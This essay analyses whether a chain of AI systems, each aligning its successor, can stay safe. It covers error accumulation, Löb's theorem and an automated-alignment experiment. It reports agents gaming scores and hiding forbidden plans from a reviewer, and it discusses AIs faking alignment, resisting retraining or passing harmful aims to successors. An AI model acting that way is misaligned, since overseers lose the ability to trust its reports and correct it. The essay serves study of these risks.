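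More capable AIs can do more damage with each lapse, so the number of lapses people can tolerate falls along the chain. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment has been improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose people would accept 20 lapses per million tasks from the first AI and 10 percent fewer from each successor. Even the best row of the table, which settles at 2, exceeds the limit from the 22nd step. The chain must also keep reducing *e* to stay within a falling limit.

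Nobody has measured *a* for a chain of AIs. It would depend partly on whether an AI sees its own fault as a problem. A model that tends to flatter people may recognise flattery as a bad habit and train it out of its successor. But a model that thinks it deserves more freedom from human control has no reason to remove that belief, and might deliberately pass it on or strengthen it. For that kind of error, *a* could easily be 1 or more.

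Correction also depends on independent checking. A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* points out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Closely related models may share blind spots, which would affect judgments throughout their research, too many for anyone to check. Clymer similarly worries that in a population of identical AIs, one persuasive bad idea could spread like a virus. He would want the AIs' faults to overlap with one another no more than human faults overlap with AI faults.

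The new error *e* depends on how much each successor differs from its predecessor and how much care goes into it. Greenblatt calls the extra work needed to stay in the basin a "tax", measured against the work of making the AI more capable. He thinks this tax could be negligible, or ten times the capability work. AIs facing a high tax and an impatient rival might have to accept a larger *e*.

A single value of *a* is probably too simple. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but goes over the rim after a hard one. In the model, *a* would be below 1 for small errors and above 1 for large ones, so one bad generation could ruin a chain that had been correcting itself. Clymer doesn't know whether alignment behaves like this. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like his basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

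### Why an AI cannot certify its equal

Perfect assurance would require each AI to prove that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern. It describes an obstacle for agents that rely on proof.

Imagine an AI called A that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It considers building B, a faster AI that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot predict everything B will do, since B is useful partly because it will find actions that A would not. To approve B, A must therefore prove a general statement about every action B might take:

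*if the axioms prove that the action is safe, then the action is safe*

This looks obvious, but A cannot prove it in general. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and any statement *P*:

*if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then the system proves P*

A therefore cannot show that B's proof of an action's safety would be reliable unless A can already prove that the action is safe, so A cannot give B general approval in advance.

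The statement "0 = 1" shows why. If A's axioms proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would imply that they also prove 0 = 1, which consistent axioms cannot do. So A cannot prove that its own axioms will never prove 0 = 1. A could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that to trust its successor, an AI would have to endorse every judgment the successor might make, which is much harder than endorsing one. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem, because it cannot affirm the soundness of its reasoning even before the change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning in this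 way, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Löb's theorem rules out a chain of AIs in which each one proves, from the axioms it shares with its successor, that everything the successor can prove is true. Language models do not need proofs before they act, so the theorem does not stop one from training a good successor.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

One approach replaces the absolute requirement with a comparison. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, agent X accepts Y as its successor if X can prove that Y cannot fail in fewer steps than X. X's design ensures that it cannot fail on its first step, so any Y it accepts cannot either. If X hands over to Y, X is therefore safe for two steps, which means Y is too, and so on indefinitely. X can easily prove that an exact copy of itself would not fail sooner than X, so it accepts the copy.

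This comparison supports an absolute conclusion because X's first step is safe by design and the comparison allows no margin. It still assumes the axioms are sound, which people must accept on other grounds. Current tools are also far from able to prove that one large neural network would never fail sooner than another.

Another approach changes the agent's goal to keeping the world safe for at least κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. Such an agent can approve successors indefinitely, according to a discussion in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. But it does not care what happens after step κ, and it believes its successors' reasoning might become inconsistent then.

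Agents can also settle for high probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They prove that certain agents that maximise expected benefit have no reason to rewrite themselves. But the proofs need strong assumptions, such as that the world does not reward or punish an agent merely for how it thinks. One proof also assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable".

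Logical induction, a method developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner that uses it can learn to trust its own later judgments. However, the method's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is much too slow to use.

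If assurance is only probabilistic, each AI could be only nearly sure of its successor, so risk would again accumulate over a long chain. Stability is also different from alignment, since an agent with harmful aims may have as little reason to change them as an agent with good aims.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Experiments have tested the more modest question of whether current AIs can correct known faults in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), written for an Anthropic fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception and giving in to jailbreaks.

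For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate program scored the trained models on several benchmarks, without showing the agents the test questions. It also rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

The leading method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark never disclosed to the agents, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best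 of roughly 150 attempts.

Another experiment more closely resembled a step in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method, which used only about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65 percent in an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

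This result makes the step more plausible, but the early version of Sonnet 5 had already had some training related to alignment, and people had chosen the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a chain.

The study also gives a rough estimate of *a* for one fault. In a run on sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), the agents closed about 29 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. If a successor inherited this fault and received the same correction, *a* would be about 0.7. That is encouraging, but researchers already knew how to measure this fault.

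The check on general ability was fairly loose. Scores for following simple, checkable instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were so small that a method usually passed unless it caused a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. If every generation could lose that much compared with the last, the losses could accumulate as they do with medical devices. This would be a particular problem for Clymer's chain, which depends on AIs following instructions.

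Some agents also cheated, and monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 cases, an agent re-ran the same method hoping to get a better score by luck. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

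### Why later steps may be harder

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks current models are quite well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he explains that researchers have so far faced only the easier version of the problem, in which people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. When a model's work becomes too complex for its overseer to understand, nobody can reliably tell whether a correction fixed a fault or only made it harder to see.

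Clymer answers that no AI in the chain has to oversee one much cleverer than itself. The AIs that do the checking become more capable along with the AIs they check. Small steps alone would not be enough, because many small shifts can add up to a large one, but better oversight could correct each shift before the next one happens.

Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but expects the gap between one model and the next to grow, because he sees AI capability as rising exponentially. Critics reply that this depends on how capability is measured, since some indices rise in a straight line. Neither measure settles the matter, because the relevant gap for the chain is between how well a new model can hide a fault and how well its predecessor can find one, and a general capability index does not measure that.

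Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a profitable company. This rewards them for gaining resources and influence, and may produce an AI that pretends to be aligned so that nobody changes its aims. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would become a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 it was still his main concern, and he thought developers had done little such training. If he is right, *e* could rise sharply just as the AIs become more useful.

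He still supports automating alignment research, but wants people to keep working on the hard problems themselves. They may have to solve some of those problems to align the first automated researcher, and a race between developers could leave that researcher too little time to solve the rest.

### A late step with no second attempt

Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that frequent releases of slightly better models let researchers learn from mistakes, so they do not have to get alignment right on the first try. It adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time.

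People can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and can still correct it. If an early AI lies about its test results, its developers can retrain it. A much later AI might hide the lie or be powerful enough to prevent the retraining. It might not need to seize power itself if it could give its successor the same harmful aims and let the successor seize power instead.

Whether developers can catch failures can matter more than the number of steps. Suppose each of fifty steps has a 1 percent chance of failing, but developers catch nine in ten failures and repeat those steps. The chain then has about a 95 percent chance of success. If developers can no longer catch failures in the last ten steps, the chance falls to about 87 percent, and those ten steps account for most of the risk.

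Hubinger calls the task at such a step "one-shotting" alignment. Developers would need a training process they trust to produce an aligned model even though they could not reliably check the result. He proposes testing such processes beforehand on models researchers have deliberately made misaligned, so they know what the tests should find.

Clymer thinks a late step in the chain is less unusual than it sounds, because an AI that could take over is still doing a research task much like the ones it trained on and would have to break its instructions to do anything else. This is a good reply if the AI's behaviour depends mainly on the task, but a weaker one if Mowshowitz is right that a capable AI would hold back until a scheme was likely to work.

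Developers can put off that moment by keeping people involved. Carlsmith points out that AIs could do all of the alignment research while people kept their role in ensuring safety. People could evaluate the work as the AIs produced it and step in when they found a problem. This would not slow the chain unless something went wrong, but the protection would last only as long as people could understand the research and stop it.
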